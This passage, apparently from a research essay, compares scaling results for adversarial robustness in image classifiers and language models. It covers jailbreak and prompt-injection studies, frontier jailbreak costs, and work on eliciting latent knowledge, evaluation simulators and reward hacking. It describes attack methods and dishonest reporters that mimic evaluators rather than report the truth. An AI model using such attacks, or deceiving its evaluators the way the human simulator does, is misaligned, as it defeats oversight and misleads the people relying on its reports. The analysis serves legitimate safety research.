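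They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, close to their estimate of human performance. Reaching the human level would take roughly 10^30 operations even with unlimited perfect data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time.

A rough calculation from the sizes of the networks and datasets suggests that the 2024 record run used about 30 times as much compute as the largest runs of Debenedetti and colleagues. Extrapolating their curve to that much compute predicts a gain of about two points over their best network, but the actual difference is nearly 14 points. The curve underestimated the gain because the training images had changed as well as the amount of compute.

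The second extrapolation fits the limited results since then. The larger transformer trained on about as many images as the 2024 record holder, counting repeats, and scored 1.3 points higher. But Bunzel found no CIFAR-10 network from after 2024 on the leaderboard, so the results cover only the beginning of the predicted curve. Progress may be slow partly because few people are still working on this benchmark.

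The figure of 10^30 operations is also very uncertain, because the human estimate lies almost exactly where the curve levels off. There, a small change in the target or in the height of the plateau changes the required compute by many orders of magnitude. For perfect data, one version of the formula gives a loss of 0.53 after 10^25 operations. Another version fits the experiments about as well, but its loss never falls below 0.52, so reaching 0.53 would take vastly more compute.

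Results on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, are more encouraging. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a gain of 11.4 points over the previous record from training a very large transformer on about a billion web images, with computation its abstract calls affordable. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reports 71.5% robust accuracy with generated images. The usual perturbation limit on ImageNet is half that on CIFAR-10, so scores on the two datasets are not comparable. But the results show that scale could still bring large gains on ImageNet, where developers had used less of it.

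### Comparing networks with people

The human estimate comes from a small experiment by Bartoldson and colleagues, in which three members of the team tried to classify the 2,629 perturbed test images that the team's best network got wrong. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set is 90.5%.

The team classed an image as valid if at least two of four raters (three humans and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one human did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In some, the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters and the network agreed on the same wrong object, for instance because the perturbation had made a horse look like something else.

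Measuring robust error against the original label assumes that no allowed perturbation changes the correct label. At 8/255, that assumption seems to fail for about 7% of the test images. If a network labels the perturbed versions of those images as people would, its answers count as errors. Part of the remaining error therefore belongs to World 1, where no amount of data or computation would help.

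Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.5% and the human score to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid images don't explain why networks do worse than people, although they do make 100% an unreasonable expectation.

The comparison probably overstates human robustness, though. The attack searched for perturbations that would fool the network, not the three raters. Human accuracy under attacks designed for human vision could be lower than 90%.

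A higher robustness score also doesn't mean that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels was right. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time, but this partly reflects the design, because anyone who agreed with one of two opposing classifiers had to disagree with the other. A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that weren't involved in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67% of the time, whereas participants agreed with one another 81% of the time.

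Robustness to small pixel changes is a narrower property than seeing images the way people do. A training method could get a perfect score on the CIFAR-10 benchmark and still produce classifiers that draw the boundaries between categories in the wrong places.

### What a slow curve can show

Complexity theory studies how the compute needed for learning grows with the size of the problem, while a scaling law keeps the problem fixed and describes how compute grows as the required performance improves. If the avoidable part of the loss shrinks as a power of compute, then halving it always multiplies the compute by the same factor. The compute is then polynomial in the precision demanded, which counts as efficient. A requirement of 3,000 years of computing therefore does not show that image classification belongs to World 4.

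The cryptographic tasks would also produce a different curve, because partial progress towards the key need not improve a learner's accuracy at all. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has instead risen steadily with better losses, data and networks. A milder computational gap could still look like this, and so could several other problems:

- **A shortage of data.** Generated images helped a great deal, but they are imperfect substitutes for new photographs. In theory, too, robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning on particular distributions.
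- **A poor algorithm.** Training can fail for reasons that have little to do with the task. When Wu and colleagues used the optimiser that works well for WideResNets, their transformer labelled only 75% of unperturbed images correctly, compared with 94% for a different optimiser.
- **An ill-posed benchmark.** Invalid images make the curve level off below 100% for every method.

All of these probably contribute on CIFAR-10, but the curve alone doesn't show how much each one does. Controlled changes are more informative. For example, improving the generated images while keeping the network fixed showed that the earlier score was not the highest the original data allowed.

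Diminishing returns are also common in tests that do not search for the most harmful change to each image. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) measured how often vision models fail under changes such as random noise, masks and image corruptions. The failure rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights.

The curve that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted also describes only adversarially trained WideResNets, and a different kind of training could have a much better curve or none of the same limits. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) may provide an example. Its network consists of units that behave like coupled oscillators, which pull one another back towards a consistent state when a perturbation disturbs a few of them. The network first learns to predict one altered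 view of an image from another, then trains on ordinary labelled images. It scored 76.6% on CIFAR-10 against a version of AutoAttack for networks with random components, without adversarial training and with far less compute than the record holders used.

The true figure must be lower, because perturbations designed to fool a different network reduced the score to 70.6%. Such perturbations should normally do less damage than a direct attack, so the direct attack probably missed some effective ones. Caution is also warranted because Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced the robust accuracy of another defence without adversarial training from 62% to 11%. If the oscillator network holds up under similar testing, even at somewhat below 70%, that would show that much of the measured cost of robustness comes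 from adversarial training rather than from the task.

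## The measured cost of robustness in language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page. Researchers can bound attacks on image classifiers with a simple limit, such as 8/255 per pixel, but no such limit covers all the wordings an attacker could try on a language model. They instead pick particular attacks, give them a budget and measure how often they succeed.

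### Size without extra training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) made the most systematic measurements in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned two families of language models into classifiers: Pythia, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion. The six tasks each had two possible answers, and included deciding whether an email is spam, a film review is positive or two passwords match. The attacker could add short text that left the correct answer unchanged. The attack success rate is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong under attack.

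Larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, a gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. On a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust on a seventh task, which required them to refuse harmful requests. The models had already been through safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the larger ones had learned more from it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists earlier results that are just as mixed. In one, models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion weights, while in another, robustness was unrelated to size between 7 and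 70 billion.

### The cost of reaching a fixed target

Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples and then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary ones. Five rounds reduced the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but used more compute in total, because each round required more.

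Canale used the published data to work out how much more. The study has a single author, who registered the analysis before looking at the results. It covers eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. For each one, Canale added up the compute spent on training and on searching for attacks until a gradient-based attack of fixed strength succeeded at most 10% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary inputs also had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value. On the spam task, all 16 training runs reached this target, and for a model with N weights

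defence compute ∝ N^0.60,

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model 100 times larger therefore needs about 100^0.60 ≈ 16 times as much defence compute, or between 7 and 36 times at the ends of the interval.

An estimate based on the number of training examples gives nearly the same result. The number needed fell with model size N as N^(−0.42), so a model 100 times larger needs about a seventh as many examples. Each example takes about 100 times as much compute to process, so the total compute is about 14 times as large.

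All Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so the compute for their original training grows in proportion to N. The compute for the defence is a shrinking fraction of that, falling from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Robust image classification adds far more, because adversarial training makes every step of the whole run take about nine times as much compute. But the spam task is easy, and the target allows one attack in ten to succeed.

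The exponent stayed below 1 in all of Canale's checks. It was 0.35 to 0.49 on three other tasks, and 0.58 when the target for spam was 5% instead of 10%. Its exact value is less certain because Howe and colleagues varied the training schedule with model size, from 60 rounds for the smallest to 5 for the largest. Canale thinks this probably inflated the cost for small models and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest models shared a schedule, but on their own they give an interval of −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to settle the matter.

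Extrapolating to much larger models is risky for another reason. Suppose the defence has to correct two kinds of weakness, and the total cost is

1,000 × N^0.5 + N

in some unit. At N = 100 the first term is 100 times the second, and the cost seems to grow as N^0.5. At N = 100 million the second term is ten times the first, and the cost grows almost in proportion to N. Canale proved that for any such sum, a fit to small models underestimates the growth at larger sizes. The spam data curve upward in this way, though the curvature could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

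The exponent also depends on the attack used in training. When Howe and colleagues trained models against random text, the gradient-based attack's success rate never fell to the 10% target for any model. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, so no exponent can be fitted.

### When the attacker's budget grows too

In Canale's calculation the attack takes the same number of steps against every model. Real attackers can take more. Howe and colleagues found that the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, grew roughly as a power of the attacker's compute:

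odds ∝ (attack compute)^a.

For example, if a were 0.5, an attacker who succeeded 2% of the time would need about 2,400 times as much compute to succeed half the time. That much compute may be expensive, but the curve showed no plateau in the attack's success rate.

For every model size, doubling the compute used to defend a model less than doubled the compute an attacker needed to keep succeeding 2% of the time. Suppose multiplying the defence compute by 100 multiplies the required attack compute by only 10. If both sides use 100 times as much compute, the attacker has ten times what is needed for a 2% success rate, so attacks succeed more often.

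This is compatible with an exponent of 0.60, because that exponent compares models of different sizes under the same attack. A developer who builds a model 100 times larger and uses 16 times as much compute to defend it can expect to hold that attack's success rate to 10%. An attacker who takes 100 times as many steps will succeed more than 10% of the time. If the relation Howe and colleagues measured holds here, bringing the rate back down would mean multiplying the defence compute by a further factor of more than 100.

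For a given amount of defence compute, larger models took more compute to attack, which favours the defender. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. Part of the reason is that every step of the attack has to run the model. Making a model 100 times larger multiplies the compute needed for the same attack by about 100, but the compute needed for its defence by only 16. An attacker can avoid some of this extra compute by developing the attack on a small model and reusing it on a large one.

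The defence also depended on where the attacker placed the added text. Howe and colleagues trained the models against attacks that added text at the end of the input. When the attacker placed the text slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the text came at the beginning, no model reliably kept its robustness.

### Reasoning at run time

Some language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them write more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, without adversarial training for the tasks tested. In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked section of the prompt that the attacker controlled. More reasoning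 usually pushed the attack success rate towards zero, both in these tasks and when the attacker hid instructions in web pages.

Forty human testers also tried to get o1-preview to break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. The average was about 16 at all three levels in between, so the benefit did not increase smoothly.

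Unlike adversarial training, extra reasoning doesn't require anyone to anticipate the perturbation set. On tasks where the attack success rate tends to zero as reasoning increases, the trained network could already produce the right answer under attack if it was given enough steps. This approach uses extra compute on every input the model processes, whereas adversarial training uses it once, during training.

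However, extra reasoning didn't help with many harmful requests. An automated attacker reworded them until o1 answered, usually within a few attempts. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because a request for dangerous information can become a legitimate question once nothing in it suggests a harmful purpose. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of inputs with the longest reasoning than on typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

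*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports results for an open-weight OpenAI model on requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when scattered pieces of information are combined. The share of safe responses rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 91% at medium effort, but only to 92% at high effort.

Images were another exception. Perturbed images fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and extra reasoning reduced this only to 39%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that run-time compute helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. They tested this on three related models that accept images, with different amounts of adversarial training.

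In one experiment, the prompt told the model to trust a written description over the image if the two conflicted. Repeating this passage was a crude way to add run-time compute. The table shows how many steps a gradient-based attack needed. In a second experiment, the models classified 200 perturbed images with and without written reasoning.

| Adversarial training | Attack steps, no such passage | Attack steps, passage repeated five times | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy, with reasoning |
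|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The attack results support the hypothesis well. The extra compute made the most robust model about two and a half times as hard to attack and barely affected the least robust one. The accuracy results are weaker evidence, since gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points differ by only six images. But two much larger models (72 and 90 billion weights) without adversarial training also gained less from reasoning on perturbed images than on clean ones.

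On this evidence, run-time compute can't fully replace robust training, at least for images. It mostly amplifies the robustness that training has already produced.

### Attack effort measured in compute

Attack success rates can hide large differences in how much computation each attempt takes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how many arithmetic operations an attacker needs before half of the attempted jailbreaks succeed. From the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights to the one with 7 billion, this number rose 20-fold for a gradient-based attack but only 2.8-fold for an attack that uses ready-made templates.

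The 20-fold increase in attack compute overstates how much resistance the larger model gained. Each step of a gradient-based attack takes compute roughly in proportion to the model's size, so a model about 15 times larger would account for most of the increase even if the attack took the same number of steps. The success rates after ten steps are easier to interpret. The gradient-based attack's rate fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, while the template attack's rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

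Additional training made one model easier to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an openly documented model with 8 billion weights, after each of the three stages of training that followed its initial training on text. The template attack succeeded 50% of the time after the first stage, in which the model learned from example answers. The rate rose to 67% after training on preferences between answers, and to 90% after reinforcement learning. The last two stages served other goals as well as safety, so the increase suggests that ordinary training can undo robustness from earlier training.

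Safety training had mixed effects. It made a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights slightly harder to attack with templates, but the success rate of the gradient-based attack rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this happened because the safety training used attacks written in ordinary language, which look nothing like the text a gradient-based search produces.

They also tested how well attacks carry over between models. Text they optimised against the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights 15% of the time, and using more compute to attack the small model did not raise that rate by much. None of their attacks were tailored to a particular defence, so a determined attacker might need less compute than they measured.

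### Frontier systems

For the most capable models, outsiders mostly measure an attacker's effort in hours or dollars. The UK's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart and found that the later one took experts about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak for certain malicious requests (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). The time it took to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours, but every system tested was still vulnerable (UKTN, *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds*, 2025).

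The gains are concentrated where developers have worked hardest. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher from the institute described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

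*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the price of a reliable jailbreak for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July, the estimated price varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. This lower bound applies only to the attacks FAR.AI tried, and other attackers may know better ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

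Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an external prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes a further improvement in the model's successor.

An earlier document, on Claude Opus 4.6, shows that the chance of success can rise sharply with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success by the 200th attempt was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance over 200 attempts was still 57.1%, even though the model was using extended reasoning.

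If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's success rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts and nearly 100% long before the 200th. The actual rate rose much more slowly, which suggests that the model consistently resisted some attacks and was easy to fool with others. An average over single attempts would not show this difference.

These frontier results are less informative about training than the Pythia experiments. They apply to whole systems, which may include filters around the model, and developers rarely publish how many resources they used for the defence. The results show that attacks now take more resources, but they don't provide a scaling exponent for the resources needed for defence.

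### Fixed attacks and the worst case

Howe and colleagues' classifiers became steadily more robust, as image classifiers did, without the stalling one would expect on a cryptographic task. Reaching Canale's target took less than 1% of the original training compute. These results show no sign of a computational gap for a fixed attack and a fixed target in the range tested.

Robust error measures the worst case, so it depends on every allowed change, not only those an attack tries. In the gradient-based tests, the attacker could add ten tokens (words or word fragments). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that allows about 10^47 different additions, of which the attack tried at most about 16,000 on each input. Although these were well chosen, a low success rate still gives only a lower bound on the robust error.

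According to the lines that Howe and colleagues fitted, defence compute has to grow faster than the attack compute it withstands. An attacker who tried all 10^47 additions would need more than 10^42 times the compute used in the test, so a developer who wanted to leave no harmful addition would have to increase defence compute by an even larger factor. The fitted lines can't be trusted that far, though. The harmful additions might run out much earlier, or a different training method might remove them all at once, but the measurements don't show whether either is possible.

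To look for a gap experimentally, researchers would have to vary the perturbation set, for instance by allowing longer additions, and measure how fast defence compute grows as the set expands. Canale's exponent instead describes growth with model size. Defending a model against ten added tokens could take less compute as the model grows, even if the compute needed to defend it against n tokens still rose exponentially with n.

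For open-ended requests, researchers would first have to establish what the right response is. If an attacker rewords a harmful request until it is a legitimate question, the correct response may change too, just as some perturbed CIFAR-10 images no longer showed the original object. Some of the remaining jailbreaks that Zaremba and colleagues counted are of this kind, and more training compute would not remove them.

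## Honesty and human values as things to be learned

Extra training compute can't teach a model the right response if the feedback doesn't determine which response is right. We can distinguish this problem from a computational one by supposing that a learner gets the same feedback but has unlimited computing power. If it would find the safe model when no practical learner can, the obstacle is computation. If it would still have to choose between safe and unsafe models that fit the feedback equally well, the obstacle is missing information, which a faster algorithm can't supply.

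A learner with unlimited computation can solve the task built from a pseudorandom function by trying every key, because the examples rule out the wrong ones. Most of the known difficulties in learning honesty and human values arise instead because the examples don't rule out every wrong answer, which more computation alone would not fix.

### Two reporters with the same reward

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The system operates a building full of locks, sensors and other devices, and its plans are too complicated for people to follow. The system's predictor forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out a plan, and people then judge the predicted video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce a video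 that looks perfect. Yet to predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report such facts.

The obvious method is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. But two very different reporters get a perfect score:

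- The direct translator finds what the predictor's state represents about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when the video would fool people, and the training data contain no such cases because nobody can label them correctly. If a few are included with wrong labels, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and scores higher than the direct translator. Unlimited computing power would not help a learner choose between the two on these data.

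Christiano and colleagues consider whether better data could separate them if a person operated the building and labeled their own tricks. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software. The operator exploits number 9, while a watcher checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the watcher now makes errors in training. But a reporter that checks all hundred weaknesses makes none, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

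AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but training assistants that can explain everything the predictor has learned might take far more compute than training the predictor did. For instance, training a network to predict how a protein folds may take much less compute than training one that can also explain why. Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more compute than training the system without an honest reporter. If people could eventually work out the right labels, but not within that limit, the shortage of information would be due to a shortage of compute. Christiano and colleagues argue that this is plausible but do not prove it. Even so, producing the feedback would take more compute than learning from it.

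### Which reporter is simpler or faster

When two reporters fit the data equally well, training may still favour one, for instance because it is simpler or takes fewer steps to run. Developers can strengthen this preference by penalising size or running time. This seems at first to favour honesty, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours.

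The dictionary grows with the predictor, but the model of human reasoning doesn't. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and think in terms of objects, such as one that moves diagonally. To report whether such an object is at some location, the direct translator must store the object's exact pattern and compare it with the grid cell by cell. This is easy for a pattern of five cells, but a pattern of a million cells takes a million comparisons. The human simulator needs only the rules by which the object appears to behave, and Christiano and colleagues assume that the computation needed to use these rules grows more slowly than the number of cells. For large enough objects, the dishonest human simulator is then both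 smaller and faster than the direct translator.

The Alignment Research Center later ran a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describe another bad reporter. This reporter uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider consistent with the video. When the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this reporter is simpler and faster too. So a reporter may depend on the predictor's internal state without translating any of it.

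A penalty on running time is more promising than one on size. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the direct translator can look up the result, while the human simulator has to infer it again from the video. If that inference is hard enough, the penalty favors the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. Computational hardness would then protect honesty, much as it protects a classifier whose adversary can't forge signatures. But the training questions must be ones that the predictor has solved and that still take a lot of computation to solve from the human point of view. An encrypted message in the video wouldn't help, because the predictor can't decrypt it either. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a dataset of such questions exists.

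They also looked for inconsistencies between answers to different questions. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the system stops them, which happens 1% of the time. A certain pattern of memory use disables the camera 49% of the time, so that it shows a safe diamond whatever happens. The predictor has learned this, but people think the pattern is harmless and put the chance of tampering at 1%. When the pattern occurs, the two reporters behave differently:

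| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 49% | About 25% |
| Reports that the diamond is safe | 1% | About 25% |
| Reports both | About 0.5% | Less than 1% |

The diamond looks safe in about half of these cases. When it does, the human simulator can't distinguish the system stopping the robber from the camera failing, because people consider the two equally unlikely. It therefore reports each in about half of the cases where the diamond looks safe, or a quarter of all cases. If the two events were unrelated, it would report both together in about 6% of all cases, but it almost never does. A person could find this pattern suspicious without knowing the truth in any single case.

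Such checks add information that individual labels lack. Whether they add enough depends partly on computation, because a dishonest reporter could learn to fake the right correlations. It would have to identify where human beliefs are wrong, and a model only twice as large as the human one might be enough for that, even if the predictor is 10^12 times as large. Faking could then take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this "very far from watertight".

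In all these arguments, computation determines which of two reporters training favors. None of them shows that the honest reporter would be hard to find if the feedback distinguished it from the other.

### Perfect feedback and the evaluation simulator

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem as a theorem. It describes the training environment with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are the agent's decisions, and one is the reward that training maximises. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can see the variable when it decides.

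In their main example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine influences all three measurements, so the system can often infer whether the sun was shining. The developers don't measure sunshine directly either, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

The definition of honesty uses the agent's own model of the world, A. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if

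Pr_A(Y = y | what the agent sees) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | what the agent sees)

for every alternative y′. An honest answer is thus the agent's best guess, and a truthful answer is one that is actually correct. A football referee who trusts a linesman with 99% accuracy gives an honest but untruthful decision when the linesman is wrong. Friedl and colleagues proved that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide for an agent that is capable enough and sees enough to determine the truth. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a reasonable way to train for honesty.

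In practice, an evaluator decides which answers count as true, and training rewards the agent for matching the evaluator's best guess. An agent that always matches that guess is an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues proved two results about the evaluation simulator.

The first concerns an evaluator who makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that maximises the reward is then an evaluation simulator. Suppose the evaluator misjudges a recognisable 5% of cases. An honest agent that knows the truth earns 95% of the possible reward and a simulator earns 100%, so better optimisation makes dishonesty more likely. Random mistakes are less harmful because no agent can anticipate them, so honest answers still earn the most reward. Systematic label errors were also much worse than random ones for halfspaces,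 but there they made the best classifier computationally hard to find, whereas here they change which agent earns the most reward.

The second result, the impossibility theorem, assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. The proof compares two goals, giving the most likely true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. In training, exactly the same behaviour satisfies both. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly therefore has perfect training performance, but becomes dishonest when the evaluator is wrong. A training method that does not favour any particular agent among those with perfect training performance may produce this one.

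More data of the same kind does not help. Suppose a developer initially considers an honest agent and an evaluation simulator equally likely. After a million correct answers, the odds are still 1 to 1, because both agents would have given every one of those answers. The theorem is an information limit because even a learner with unlimited computing power, which could list every agent that fits the feedback, would have both on its list.

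Much of the conclusion follows from the assumption of indifference, and the theorem shows only that training *may* produce a dishonest agent. Real training methods are not indifferent. Gradient descent is more likely to produce some networks than others that fit the data equally well, though nobody knows whether this bias favours honesty. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues studied were meant to create a bias towards honesty. Developers could also use feedback that depends on more than behaviour, such as the network's internal computations, or they could accept a high probability of honesty instead of certainty.

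The theorem also assumes that the evaluator's judgement fails somewhere outside the training situations. Better instruments can shrink the set of situations where it fails. For example, astronomers had inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle checked it with a telescope. But the theorem still applies if the evaluator errs in even one situation that training doesn't cover.

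To simplify the problem further, Friedl and colleagues assume that developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. Without this assumption, even defining honesty would be harder. They also assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world. They acknowledge that an AI system might know more than people simply because it has more compute, but they set that possibility aside, so the theorem gives no evidence for or against a computational gap.

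### Agreement on values

A similar question about human values is how much people must tell an AI system before it ranks outcomes as they would. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) proposed studying this as a conversation between rational agents and asked how long they need to reach agreement. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), contains the main bounds.

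There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each of D possible situations. Each agent knows only that it is in one of several situations. The agents take turns announcing the value they currently expect, and each announcement lets the others rule out some situations. They stop when, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected values differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

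A small example shows how announcements carry information. Four situations are equally likely, and a plan is acceptable in situations 1 and 4. A person can tell whether the situation is among the first two or the last two. An AI system can tell only whether it is situation 4. The actual situation is 1.

| Speaker | Announced chance that the plan is acceptable | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1/2 | Nothing, because it would be 1/2 in every situation |
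| AI system | 1/3 | It isn't situation 4, where the system would have announced 1 |
| Person | 1/2 | It isn't situation 3, where the person would now have announced 0 |
| AI system | 1/2 | The two agree |

The AI system and the person agree on 1/2 although the plan is in fact acceptable. Agreement means only that the AI system's expectations match the person's, which can be mistaken.

Nayebi proved that for some objectives and initial beliefs, every possible protocol has to exchange at least about

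M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. With 10 objectives, two agents and ε = 0.01, that is about 270 bits, up to a constant factor. Ten times as many objectives need ten times as many bits, and ten times as many agents need a hundred times as many, since every pair has to agree. The quadratic growth matters less if AI systems have to agree only with people and not with one another.

The bound is again an information limit. It applies even to agents with unlimited computing power, because they still have to receive the information from somewhere. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", but whether that is true depends on how many objectives human values contain. For a million objectives and two agents, the formula gives only 27 million bits, or about three megabytes. The amount becomes unmanageable if almost every situation needs its own objective, because a hundred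 yes-or-no features describe about 10^30 situations.

For a narrower class of protocols the number of situations enters the bound directly, and the agents need at least about

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε))

bits, where ν measures how far apart their initial beliefs are. In these protocols each bit can shift the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor, and the agents first work out a common starting point, or prior, by a particular method. With one objective, two agents, ν = 0.1 and 30 yes-or-no features, this comes to about 400 million bits. Nayebi also gives a protocol that always succeeds. The number of messages it needs grows with D while the agents are finding a common prior, but not afterwards. Agents that already share a prior avoid the dependence on D altogether.

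### Running times and rare situations

Nayebi's analysis accounts for computation when the agents must estimate expectations by sampling because they can't calculate them exactly. In one worked case that looks very easy, two agents share a prior and a single objective, and ε and δ are both 1/2. The agents must also be nearly indistinguishable from perfect reasoners to an observer. Agreement then takes about 10^(10^13) sampling and evaluation steps, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

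This number is an upper bound on the running time of one protocol, so it doesn't show that agreement is hard. The exponent in the formula contains N^21, which is about two million even for two agents. A better protocol or a tighter analysis might reduce it enormously.

Nayebi proves a lower bound for protocols based on sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only about a rare situation, they must sample until it occurs. If its probability is one in a million, this takes about a million samples. If its probability shrinks exponentially with D, the number of samples grows exponentially with D. Collecting these samples takes time, but the underlying problem is that data without the rare situation contain no information about it.

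Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend, for instance by finding situations where the reward is wrong. The conclusion goes further than the proof. With D = 100, a probability of e^(−100) is about 4 × 10^(−44), so such a situation would in practice never arise by chance. It matters only if an attacker or a strongly optimised system seeks it out, and the sampling bound doesn't describe that search. The bound also doesn't show that every reward function has a harmful error in a rare situation.

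The worst case also assumes that a learner can infer nothing about rare situations from common ones. Learners of simple rules such as conjunctions can infer something, although a PAC guarantee doesn't extend to the rarest inputs. It is therefore sensible to concentrate testing on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, as the paper advises, even if reward hacking is not inevitable.

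### Objections to the bounds on agreement

The most important objection from readers of an online summary was that a language model may learn most of what there is to know about human values from its initial training on text. Developers would then only have to point to the right part of what it already knows. The author replied that such a pointer is an index into a large set of possibilities, which the model must have learned to distinguish during training, so the bound still applies to the total. The objector answered that some bits are much easier to obtain than others, since 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10^15 bits, more than a network can store.

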